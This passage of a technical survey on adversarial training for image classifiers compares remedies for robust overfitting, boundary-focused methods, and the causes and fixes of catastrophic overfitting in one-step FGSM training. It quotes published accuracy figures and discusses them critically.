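The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 18-layer networks. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* found that slight differences in training set-up can change robust accuracy by 5 points, so each remedy should be compared only with the baseline from the same group. Stutz and colleagues' figures are less precise because they come from 1,000 test images.

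| Group | Method | Early stopping | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong, Xu and colleagues | Standard | 47.74% | 41.84% |
| | Label smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% |
| | Distillation and weight averaging | 50.42% | 49.83% |
| | Averaged past predictions | 50.59% | 49.62% |
| Dong, Liu and Shang | Standard | 47.35% | 41.42% |
| | Calibrated soft labels | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| Stutz and colleagues | Standard | 45.4% | 37.2% |
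| | Label smoothing | 46.0% | 38.8% |
| | Weight averaging | 47.0% | 40.0% |
| | Random label noise | 44.5% | 43.8% |
| | Adversarial weight perturbation | 46.4% | 45.7% |

Early stopping recovers 6 to 8 points by itself. The best remedies almost eliminate the fall, but they are only 1 to 3 points better than standard training when both use early stopping. Most of their apparent gain at the end of training is robustness that the standard model had at its peak and then lost.

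The label smoothing results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the label-noise explanation. Smoothing gives every wrong class the same small probability, whatever the image, and recovers only 2 or 3 points at the end of training. A uniform correction should do little if some images should have much less certain labels than others. But assigning random labels to some images gives the network the same target on average and recovers 6.6 points. Stutz and colleagues suggest that the added randomness may be responsible, which points towards memorisation rather than the average accuracy of the labels.

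The explanations also differ in what they predict for very long training. Ordinary networks that train on noisy labels sometimes get worse and then improve again, so Dong, Liu and Shang expected the same in robust overfitting. With a constant learning rate, the robust test error of a fairly large network started to fall again after about 1,000 epochs, while a medium-sized network only got worse and a small one never overfitted. Neither sharpness nor the loss of shared features predicts this recovery without further assumptions.

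Wrong labels may not be the only cause of robust overfitting. A highly robust teacher makes more accurate predictions on perturbed images, but Lee and Chung's results with confident teachers suggest that even an accurate label can cause overfitting when the student has no robust features to support it. A suitable label for a perturbed image therefore depends on both the image and the network that has to learn the label.

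## Examples near the boundary and the labels they inherit

If the original label is wrong for certain perturbed images, every training method that uses it should fail on those images. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang and colleagues looked for such shared failures on CIFAR-10 by training four ResNet-18 models, one each with standard adversarial training, TRADES, MART and Consistency-AT. Consistency-AT makes two randomly altered copies of each image, attacks both, and trains the model to give them similar predictions.

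They first attacked each model separately with ten steps of PGD and counted how many of the four models failed on each test image. For more than 80% of the images, either all four failed or none did. Each model fails on 46% to 48% of the images, so if the failures were independent, this would happen for only about 13% of them.

In the second experiment, they attacked one of the four models and split the perturbed images into those that fooled it and those that didn't. They then gave the same images to the other three models. Whichever model they attacked, the images that fooled it were far more likely than the rest to fool the other three.

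Wang and colleagues say that up to 40% of the perturbed images always fail. They infer that training on the original label is "overstrict" for such images, so they propose adding classes for them.

### Other causes of shared failures

All four methods use the original label, so these experiments never varied the supposed cause. The four models also share an architecture and training images, and either could make them fail together.

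Some of the failures would happen without an attack. Each model misclassifies 17% to 22% of the clean test images, and a perturbation that raises the loss will rarely correct the mistake. If the models misclassify mostly the same clean images, these could make up as many as 17 of the 40 percentage points. They could also explain part of the second experiment's results. If all four models classify a clean picture of a cat as a dog, they will probably all misclassify its perturbed version too, whatever the perturbation is. Testing the clean versions on the other models would show how large this effect is.

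The models may also have too few parameters. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that after 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, even large networks misclassified some perturbed training images, and adding many more parameters lowered this error only slightly. With a budget of 16/255, the networks had trouble fitting even the clean training images. Four ResNet-18 models may therefore fail on the same images because those images need a more complicated boundary than a ResNet-18 can easily learn. This explanation fits Lee and Chung's unlearnable images, which a larger network can classify robustly and a smaller one can't.

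The models may also lack data. Robust overfitting shows that a network can fit the original labels of most perturbed training images and still be far less robust on new images. Models trained on the same 50,000 images lack the same kinds of examples, so they are likely to fail on test images of those kinds.

Finally, some images may lie where classes overlap, so close to even the best possible boundary that a small perturbation will fool any accurate model.

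Larger models provide a partial test of these explanations. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, which also trains on original labels, fails on only 26% of the test images under AutoAttack. If the ResNet-18 models always fail on 40%, the larger model must be right on at least 14 of those 40 percentage points. A network with enough parameters and data can therefore learn the original label robustly for about a third of the images that the ResNet-18 models always get wrong. Those labels could still be poor targets for a ResNet-18, which can't learn everything the larger network can.

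### Margins that grow too large

Even when the original label is right, enclosing the perturbed image can push the boundary too far. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training of deep networks increases the margin, the distance from an image to the boundary, more than necessary in certain adversarial directions. They attribute the loss of clean accuracy to this increase.

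Suppose an attack moves a cat image along a line, and the nearest dog image in the training set lies 10ε away on the same line. Adversarial training requires "cat" up to a distance of ε and "dog" from 9ε onwards, but sets no target in between. If the boundary ends up at 6ε, the cat is far better protected than the budget requires, and the model misclassifies any new dog image that lies between ε and 6ε.

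Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT), places an extra training example in this gap. If δ is the perturbation that PGD finds, the helper example is $x + 2\delta$. *HALO* (2025) explains that the helper example's label is the class an ordinary, non-robust model predicts for $x + \delta$. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes HAT's loss as TRADES with an added term for the helper examples.

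HAT therefore trains the model to classify the picture as "cat" when it is perturbed at the usual budget. If the ordinary model classifies that perturbed picture as "dog", HAT also trains the model to classify it as "dog" when the perturbation is twice as large, so the boundary has to lie between the two. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli call the helper examples wrongly labelled, but the wrong labels can still improve clean accuracy because they hold the boundary back from places where real dog images may lie.

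*Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists a ResNet-18 trained with HAT that has 84.90% clean accuracy and 49.08% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. That model is about as robust as Mahdi and colleagues' TRADES model with the same architecture and recovers about 2 of the nearly 12 points of clean accuracy that TRADES loses. Either excessive margins cause only a small part of the loss, or the helper examples remove only some of the excess margin.

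*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) similarly attributes the trade-off to boundaries that include too much, so that clean examples of one class mix with perturbed examples of another.

### Changing the perturbation or the weight for each image

HAT perturbs every image with the full budget. Other methods use weaker perturbations for images near the boundary.

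*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) introduced friendly adversarial training (FAT), which stops PGD as soon as the model misclassifies the image, or a few steps later. If the first step of 2/255 makes the model classify a cat as a dog, training uses that image instead of one that has moved the full 8/255 and may lie far inside the dog class. As the model becomes more robust, PGD needs more steps to fool it, so the perturbations get stronger over the course of training. Stopping early also saves computation.

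On a 32-layer network, FAT has a reported clean accuracy of 88.18%, compared with 86.62% for standard adversarial training. Both have about 47% accuracy against 20-step PGD. Since the robustness figures come from PGD alone, they don't show that FAT would do equally well under AutoAttack.

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training chooses a separate perturbation budget for each image to maximise the image's distance from the decision boundary. It does not perturb images that the model already misclassifies.

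*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, or GAIRAT, starts from the opposite view. If a network can't fit every perturbed image, it should concentrate on those near the boundary, because they are the easiest to attack and have the most influence on where the boundary lies. GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps for which the prediction stays correct. With at most $K$ steps, the weight of the image in the loss is

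$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

before the algorithm rescales the weights in each batch. The constant λ sets how evenly the weights are spread, and a very large λ gives standard adversarial training. For λ = 0 and $K = 10$, an image that the model misclassifies from the start has a weight of almost 1. The weight is 0.98 for an image that survives three steps, 0.02 for one that survives seven, and 0.00005 for one that survives all ten. The model therefore almost ignores the images that it already protects well.

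GAIRAT's reported accuracy against 20-step PGD was 53.76%, 7 points above standard training's. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained the model and repeated the attack with the logits multiplied by 10 before the softmax. Accuracy fell to 43.89%, below standard training's 46.73% under ordinary PGD. The same scaling weakened the attack against standard training and FAT. Running PGD for 200 small steps had not revealed the problem.

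The scaling probably works because it changes which classes the attack pushes towards. The gradient of the cross-entropy weights each wrong class by its probability. If the logits are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 and the first class is correct, the two wrong classes have probabilities of 34% and 25%, so the attack pushes towards both at once. Multiplying the logits by 10 changes these probabilities to 11.8% and 0.6%, and the attack then pushes almost entirely towards the more probable one. Larger logits improve PGD here, whereas smaller ones improved it on the overconfident model that Croce and Hein examined.

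Hitaj and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack, but *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) lists AutoAttack results for GAIRAT and MMA. It also includes MAIL, which, like GAIRAT, gives more weight to images near the boundary but uses the model's probabilities to find them. The table compares these with HAT and with the standard results from Wang and colleagues (ResNet-18) and Levi and Kontorovich (WRN-34-10). Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, on CIFAR-10.

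| Method | Change for images near the boundary | 18-layer network | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 82.92% / 46.74% | 85.10% / 51.52% |
| HAT | Helper example beyond the budget (for all images) | 84.90% / 49.08% | 86.12% / 51.75% |
| MMA | Smaller perturbation | 85.50% / 37.20% | 87.80% / 43.10% |
| GAIRAT | Larger weight | 78.70% / 37.70% | 83.00% / 41.80% |
| MAIL | Larger weight | 79.50% / 39.60% | 82.20% / 43.30% |

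MMA gains about 2.6 points of clean accuracy but is 8 to 10 points less robust than standard training. GAIRAT and MAIL are worse on both measures. Only HAT improves on both, though on the larger network its robust accuracy is practically the same as that of standard training. These results don't support the idea that images near the boundary need extra emphasis. GAIRAT's advantage existed only against attacks that used its logits unchanged.

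### Hard examples whose logits change less

Methods like GAIRAT assume that a perturbed image fools the model because the model hasn't learned it well enough. Wang and Liu tested this assumption by measuring how much an attack changes the model's logits, which they call the model's perception of the image. Their measure is the mean squared difference between the clean and perturbed logits over the $K$ classes:

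$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(z_k(x') - z_k(x)\big)^2$$

A low value means that the model's output is consistent throughout the ball. Adversarial training usually aims for this consistency, so Wang and Liu treat low values as a sign that the model has learned the image well.

Wang and Liu trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 and compared the perturbed test images that each model misclassified with those it classified correctly. When they tested an ordinary model with random noise, the logits changed more for the misclassified images, as one would expect. The same was true of a model trained on random noise. But when they attacked an adversarially trained model with 20-step PGD, the logits changed less for the misclassified images. They conclude that the model has already learned these hard examples better than the ones it classifies correctly, and that it misclassifies them because its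 decision boundary runs too close to them.

The measurement shows that a small change is enough to misclassify these images, but "better learned" is a debatable description. Suppose an attack changes one picture's logits from (6, 0, 0) to (4, 1, 1) and another's from (1, 0.5, 0) to (0.5, 1, 0), where the first class is correct for both. The first picture has a mean squared change of 2, and the model still classifies it correctly. The second has a change of only 0.17, but the model misclassifies it because its clean logits were almost tied. The small change therefore doesn't mean that the model has learned the second picture well.

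The misclassified group also includes images that the model gets wrong without an attack, about a third of the group judging by the model's clean and robust accuracy. An attack on these images counts as a success even if it doesn't change their logits. Repeating the comparison on images with equally large clean margins would show whether hard examples really are more consistent than others.

Wang and Liu argue that too much consistency is harmful because the model learns to treat the perturbation as noise and ignores information that could help place the boundary. They therefore want the logits to change smoothly as the image moves from $x$ to $x'$, as long as the predicted class stays the same. Their method, Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT), adds a term for an intermediate image $\tilde{x} = x + \alpha(x' - x)$:

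$$-\log p_y(x') + \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\!\left(\frac{z(\tilde x) - z(x)}{\alpha},\; \frac{z(x') - z(\tilde x)}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

They normally set α to 0.5, which puts $\tilde{x}$ halfway between the clean and perturbed images. If the correct class has a logit of 6 on the clean image and 4 on the perturbed one, the penalty for that logit is zero when the halfway value is 5. If the halfway value is 5.9, nearly all of the change happens in the second half. Dividing the change in each half by 0.5 gives −0.2 and −3.8, and their squared difference is about 13.

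The penalty is also zero if the logit stays at 6 throughout, so RPAT doesn't directly prevent the excessive consistency that Wang and Liu blame for the trade-off. It penalizes only uneven change, which discourages curvature in the model's output. Wang and Liu describe the method in these terms in their theorems, and a smoother output could explain its benefit even if their account of hard examples is wrong.

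Adding RPAT to ReBAT, a method that averages weights and is meant to keep the attack and the training in balance, raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.25% to 86.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 54.78% to 54.97% on WRN-34-10. With MART on ResNet-18, however, RPAT lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raised robustness by 0.3 points.

### Perturbation strength near the boundary

In *Robust Alignment* (April 2026), Wang and colleagues tested the effect of weakening training perturbations only for images near the boundary. They defined a boundary image as one that the model classifies correctly but that an attack with a budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual, can push across the boundary. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, then repeated the training with the perturbations of the boundary images reduced to 0.8/255 or removed.

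Neither change had much effect on the model's final robustness, and the weak perturbations improved its clean accuracy. When Wang and colleagues instead reduced the perturbations of all the other correctly classified images, robustness fell sharply. They conclude that full-strength perturbations of boundary images complicate the boundary without making the model more robust.

But the two groups probably differ greatly in size. The standard ResNet-18 from *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* lost 11.5 points of accuracy under an AutoAttack budget of 2/255. If the loss is proportional to the budget, a budget of 0.8/255 would cause errors on about 5% of the images. Changing how the model trains on 5% of the images should matter less than changing how it trains on most of the rest, wherever the 5% lie. In the MART experiments, leaving 13% of the training images unperturbed also had little effect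 when the model classified them correctly. A fairer comparison would weaken the perturbations of a group of the same size far from the boundary.

The baseline also follows MMA in leaving misclassified images unperturbed, which drastically reduced robustness in the MART experiments. The baseline may therefore have had less robustness to lose than ordinary adversarial training.

The remedy, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), uses weak perturbations of a fixed size for boundary images. It also makes two randomly altered copies of each image, attacks both, and blends the perturbed copies. The model has to give the blend the average of its predictions on the two unperturbed copies. If it gives "cat" 90% on one copy and 70% on the other, the target for an equal blend is 80%. With the original label, the target would be 100%, so this term is a little more lenient.

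The table compares RAAT and RPAT with the methods they build on, using ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.92% / 46.74% | 56.56% / 25.02% | 46.32% / 17.07% |
| Standard with RPAT | 83.20% / 48.00% | 58.22% / 24.88% | 47.68% / 17.77% |
| RAAT | 83.69% / 47.94% | 58.53% / 25.65% | 46.77% / 17.88% |
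| Consistency-AT | 83.42% / 47.72% | 58.53% / 25.39% | 46.54% / 17.60% |
| Consistency-AT with RPAT | 84.12% / 48.98% | 60.33% / 26.31% | 49.74% / 18.84% |

RAAT improves on standard training on every dataset, but it beats the older Consistency-AT by at most 0.3 points. Adding RPAT to Consistency-AT gives the best results in the table, with the largest gain on Tiny-ImageNet. But on CIFAR-10, none of these methods recovers more than a small part of the lost clean accuracy.

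Three papers with Yanyun Wang as lead author give different explanations for the trade-off. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* attributes it to the label, the RPAT study to excessive consistency, and *Robust Alignment* to a mismatch between changes in the image and changes in the network's internal representation. The last two explanations are closely related, since both imply that the model's output should change with the perturbation while the predicted class stays the same. RPAT and RAAT achieve this without a new class, so their gains don't show that the original label is wrong.

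### Perturbations that change the true class

Sometimes the perturbation changes what a person sees, so the original label is wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) calls such images invariance-based adversarial examples. Unlike in ordinary adversarial examples, the true class changes while the model's prediction stays the same.

Protecting a model against ordinary adversarial examples can make it more vulnerable to perturbations that change the true class but not the model's prediction. Suppose a perturbation within the budget turns a handwritten 3 into something people read as an 8. A model that predicts "3" for every perturbation within the budget counts as robust on this image, but it is wrong about the perturbed digit. Standard adversarial training may teach the model this mistake by keeping the label "3" for the perturbed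 digit.

The study produced perturbations of this kind against both adversarially trained and certified models. A certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction. If one of those perturbations changes the true class, the certificate also guarantees that the model will misclassify the perturbed input.

On MNIST, researchers often use a budget of 0.3, which lets an attacker fade part of a white stroke from 1 to 0.7 and raise black background pixels from 0 to 0.3. These changes may be enough to suggest a digit that doesn't match the label. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be both accurate and robust.

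The large distances that Yang and colleagues measured between MNIST classes don't rule out such changes, because a perturbed 3 can look like an 8 without matching any 8 in the dataset. The balls around the dataset's images can therefore be separate even though some contain images whose true class differs from that of the image at the center.

The usual CIFAR-10 budget is much smaller, about 0.03 on the same scale, and a perturbed cat usually still looks like a cat. But the images are tiny, and some are ambiguous even before the attack. In a human test by Bartoldson and colleagues, about a tenth of the attacked images no longer looked like their original class. Training on similar images adds labels that are wrong by human judgement, not only in the statistical sense used in the label-noise account of robust overfitting.

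If the share is similar for attacks on the ResNet-18 models, these pictures can make up at most about a quarter of the 40% that always fail. The share may well differ, because fooling a more robust model can require changes that look more like another class. Asking people to label the images that always fail, both clean and perturbed, would show how many have the wrong label.

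## The cost of computation and the failure of one-step training

The training algorithm has to compute the perturbation first, whatever label the perturbed image gets, and this takes most of the training time. An ordinary update needs one forward pass to calculate the loss and one backward pass to calculate the gradient of the weights. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass. An update with $K$ steps takes $K+1$ pairs of passes, so training with ten-step PGD takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

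Measured differences are often smaller. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 in 780 minutes without attacks and in 5,418 minutes with seven-step PGD, which is 6.9 times as long rather than 8. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, report 0.57 hours for ordinary training of a ResNet-18 and 2.34 hours with ten-step PGD, which is 4.1 times as long. An attack step saves some work because it doesn't need the gradient of the weights. With a small network on a fast chip, tasks such as loading images may also take up much of the ordinary training time. Training time also depends on the code. In You and Lee's tests, two one-step methods with the same number of passes took 0.58 and 0.86 hours.

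### Reusing the gradient

The backward pass that calculates the gradient of the weights can continue to the image at little extra cost. Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training uses that one pass for both purposes:

1. Add the current perturbation δ to a batch of images, and calculate the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights and the images in one backward pass.
2. Change the weights to lower the loss.
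3. Move every value of δ by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to the budget.
4. Do this $m$ times with the same batch, then use the final δ as the starting point for the next batch.

The algorithm divides the number of epochs by $m$, so the total number of passes is the same as in ordinary training. With $m = 8$, a schedule of 200 epochs becomes 25 epochs, each with eight updates per batch. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255.

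| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, $m = 2$ | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, $m = 8$ | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, $m = 10$ | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

Few repeats leave the perturbations weak, while too many consecutive repeats on the same images lower clean accuracy. The method also made adversarial training practical on ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues trained a model with 40% accuracy under PGD in about two days on four GPUs, whereas earlier groups had used 53 and 128 GPUs.

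### One step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, noticed that free training always starts its attack from a leftover perturbation, which has little to do with the new images. They suspected that any non-zero start would work as well. Their method picks a random point η in the ball and takes a single FGSM step from there:

$$\delta = \operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\eta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y))\big)$$

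For ε = 8/255, they found that a step size α of 10/255 worked best. The next table shows how long three methods took to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the same network and hardware.

| Method | Pairs of passes per update | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, $m = 8$ | 1 | 13.08 | 80 | 17.44 |
| FGSM from a random start | 2 | 25.36 | 15 | 6.34 |
| Seven-step PGD | 8 | 104.94 | 10 | 17.49 |

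The time per epoch is almost exactly proportional to the number of passes. Free training has the fastest epochs but needs so many of them that it takes as long as PGD in total.

The best-known result of this work is the reduction in training time from more than three days to six minutes, measured against Mądry and colleagues' original PGD code, which took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. Most of that reduction came from a smaller network, lower numerical precision and a much shorter training schedule, which together brought PGD down to 17.49 minutes. The one-step attack made training a further 2.8 times faster.

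Wong and colleagues conclude that their one-step method is as effective as PGD training. Its robust accuracy of 46.06% matches the published PGD result of 45.80%. But PGD reached 50.69% when they trained it for longer with their own faster techniques. One-step training does produce real robustness. On MNIST networks small enough to verify exactly, 96.8% of the digits were provably safe at a budget of 0.1 after one-step training, compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

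### Catastrophic overfitting

Small changes to this recipe make it fail. When Wong and colleagues started the attack at the clean image, the model had 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy against PGD. With a random start and a step of 16/255, the figures were 86.05% and 0.00%. They called this failure catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD collapses on the training images as well, unlike in robust overfitting.

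*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) recorded a typical case with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, test accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Using checkpoints taken every 25 batches, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) found that the fall took about 75 batches, less than a fifth of an epoch. Clean accuracy rose at the same time, so someone who checks only clean images and the training attack will think the model is improving. A weak multi-step test can also mislead, since accuracy against three steps of PGD rose to 86% after the collapse, although ten steps broke the model.

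### The loss of local linearity

FGSM is exact only when the loss is linear inside the ball. If the loss curves, FGSM's single long step can overshoot the point where the loss is highest.

For example, suppose an attack moves an image a distance $t$ towards a corner of the ball, where $t = 8$ is the full budget. If the correct class leads its strongest rival by $3 - 0.5t$, the lead falls from 3 to −1 at the corner, and FGSM finds the mistake. If the lead is instead $3 - 2t + t^2/4$, it also falls at first, so FGSM jumps to $t = 8$, where the lead is back to 3. PGD with steps of 2 stops at $t = 4$, where the lead is −1. The model is wrong everywhere between $t = 2$ and $t = 6$, but FGSM misses this because it checks only $t = 0$ and $t = 8$.

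*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports this shape in real networks. A few batches before the collapse, the decision boundary starts to wrap around the clean image and its FGSM example, and the network then assigns the space between them to another class. In one collapsed model trained at 8/255, FGSM accuracy was high at a budget of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. Once the attack fails, its examples are no harder than clean images, so the algorithm is in effect doing ordinary training, which explains why clean accuracy rises.

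Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure linearity by gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image and at a random point in the ball around it. During the collapse, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradients ended up almost at right angles.

They also produced the failure in a network with one layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise. Setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. They couldn't find such a filter in deep networks.

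### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by varying the perturbations, since plain FGSM uses only the corners of the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD perturbation to a corner before training on it. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD, so variety inside the ball isn't necessary.

Their explanation is that the random start makes perturbations shorter, because clipping cuts off part of the step. At ε = 8/255, the average ℓ2 length is about that of a plain FGSM step of 7/255, and the loss curves less over a shorter distance. With early stopping in all three cases, plain FGSM reached 45.35% robust accuracy with a step of 7/255 and 36.35% with the full step of 8/255, compared with 45.60% for FGSM with a random start. The random start only raised the largest safe budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and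 at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one-step training collapsed with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 but stayed stable with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255. Perturbation length may also explain this result, because the ℓ∞ budget allows perturbations almost 14 times as long in ℓ2 distance. The comparison therefore can't show that the norm itself matters.

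### A weak attack, not the shared boundary

Catastrophic overfitting comes from a weak inner attack, so it is not evidence against the shared boundary. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained the same network with FGSM and with ten-step PGD, using the same perturbation budget and original labels. Robust accuracy ended at 0.00% with FGSM and 50.48% with PGD. If putting clean and perturbed images in one class caused the collapse, PGD training should have collapsed too.

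A collapsed model lacks the shared region that adversarial training is supposed to produce, because gaps remain where the attack never reached. Two-step PGD and free training can also collapse, but only at larger perturbation budgets than plain FGSM, as one would expect if collapse depends on the strength of the attack relative to the size of the ball.

### Keeping the gradients aligned

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for misaligned gradients to the FGSM training loss:

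$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\,1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\big]$$

If the gradients at two points are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), their cosine is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.4. GradAlign prevented the collapse in CIFAR-10 tests even at 32/255. But the penalty contains gradients, so the weight update needs the gradient of a gradient, and training takes about three times as long as with FGSM alone. It requires as much computation as five-step PGD, measured by the number of passes.

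GradAlign can take longer than full PGD training. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) measured 35,944 seconds for GradAlign on Tiny-ImageNet and 28,575 for PGD. In You and Lee's CIFAR-10 tests, GradAlign took 3.02 hours and reached 45.75% AutoAttack accuracy, while ten-step PGD took 2.34 hours and reached 48.33%.

Teymourian and colleagues get similar information with almost no extra computation by comparing two gradients that one-step training already calculates, one at the starting point and one at the perturbed image. In one run, this measure began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy separated. Their method, SORA, uses the same gradients to estimate how linear the loss is and shortens the next attack's steps if the loss is curving. It also draws a separate random step size for each pixel value, so the network can't adapt to one fixed distance.

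### The hidden-trigger account

Gradient alignment describes how the loss changes but not what the network has learned. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a small pattern in training images so that the network later responds to the pattern instead of the picture. They propose that FGSM perturbations come to contain a faint pattern for each class. A network that learns to recognise the "cat" pattern can classify a perturbed cat image correctly without becoming any more robust.

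To test this, they averaged the perturbations of each class during training and penalised perturbations for resembling their class average. For FGSM training from a random start on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 16/255, the penalty raised final accuracy against ten-step PGD from 0.00% to 33.99%. This supports the account, though a penalty can stabilise training for other reasons. The patterns also seem weak, because in their measurements the perturbations of different classes largely overlap after the collapse.

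Collapsed networks also had a few weights far larger than the rest, which Zhao and colleagues suspect carry the response to the trigger. Their remedy multiplies each weight's deviation from the layer's mean absolute weight $\bar w$ by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{|w-\bar w|}{\bar w} - 10\right)$$

and adds the results to the loss, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The multiplier is 0.007 for a deviation of five times the mean, 1 for ten times and 148 for fifteen times, so the penalty affects little except outliers. The table shows results at the end of training with a budget of 16/255.

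| Training | Clean | FGSM | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random start | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| With GradAlign | 70.86% | 69.51% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| With the outlier penalty | 74.84% | 46.81% | 36.21% | 15.70% |

All three runs with the outlier penalty stayed stable. An ordinary penalty on large weights didn't prevent the collapse. GradAlign's failure here conflicts with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results at the same budget, so its protection seems to depend on the training set-up. With the outlier penalty, the model's accuracy against AutoAttack is less than half its accuracy against ten-step PGD, so the penalty prevents a total collapse but doesn't make the model very robust.

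### Drifting weights

Pan studies how a network's weights change as it goes from robust to collapsed. In Pan's main experiment, a moving average of the weights kept 44% to 46% robust accuracy while the current weights collapsed. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones removed 69% to 77% of the robustness but changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so nothing corrects the drift.

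The 7.5% figure may understate the change. Pan's set-up uses strong label smoothing, so the loss on ten classes can't fall below about 1.44. A model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of 2.30. At a loss of 1.8, a 7.5% change is about a sixth of the range between those two values.

The remedy is to replace the weights with their average whenever validation accuracy against PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan combined this with a one-step method that penalises differences between clean and perturbed logits. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none did with them, and AutoAttack accuracy then averaged 50.45%. Training took 1.05 hours, compared with about 2 for PGD. A threshold of 10 points reset one run an epoch too late and left it with 7.94% accuracy. The method also requires the averaged weights to be robust, and it doesn't fix plain FGSM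 training.

### A quadratic bound on the loss

You and Lee leave the attack alone and change the loss that the weight update minimises. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits with limited curvature, so the loss on the perturbed image can't exceed

$$L(z) + (z'-z)\cdot(p-y) + \tfrac14\|z'-z\|^2$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the clean and perturbed logits, $p$ is the list of clean probabilities, and $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For clean logits of 2, 1 and 0 and perturbed logits of 1, 1.5 and 0, with the first class correct, the three terms are 0.41, 0.46 and 0.31. They add up to 1.18, slightly more than the true loss of 1.10.

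Training on this bound penalises any large change in the logits, including changes that the one-step attack has only partly exposed. The training still uses the original label and pulls the clean and perturbed outputs together, so the boundary remains shared. The table lists clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. N-FGSM is a one-step method with stronger starting noise and no clipping.

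| Method | Usual loss | Quadratic bound | Extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random start | 84.32% / 43.34% | 71.13% / 38.48% | 0.30 |
| N-FGSM | 81.21% / 45.17% | 80.76% / 47.00% | 0.12 |
| GradAlign | 82.93% / 45.75% | 79.75% / 47.33% | 0.25 |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.53% / 48.33% | 80.24% / 49.91% | 0.30 |

The bound adds 1.6 to 1.8 points of robustness to three of these methods but makes FGSM from a random start much worse. According to You and Lee, this is because the attack often produces poor adversarial examples, and smoothing the loss around the wrong points doesn't help.

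### What one-step training saves

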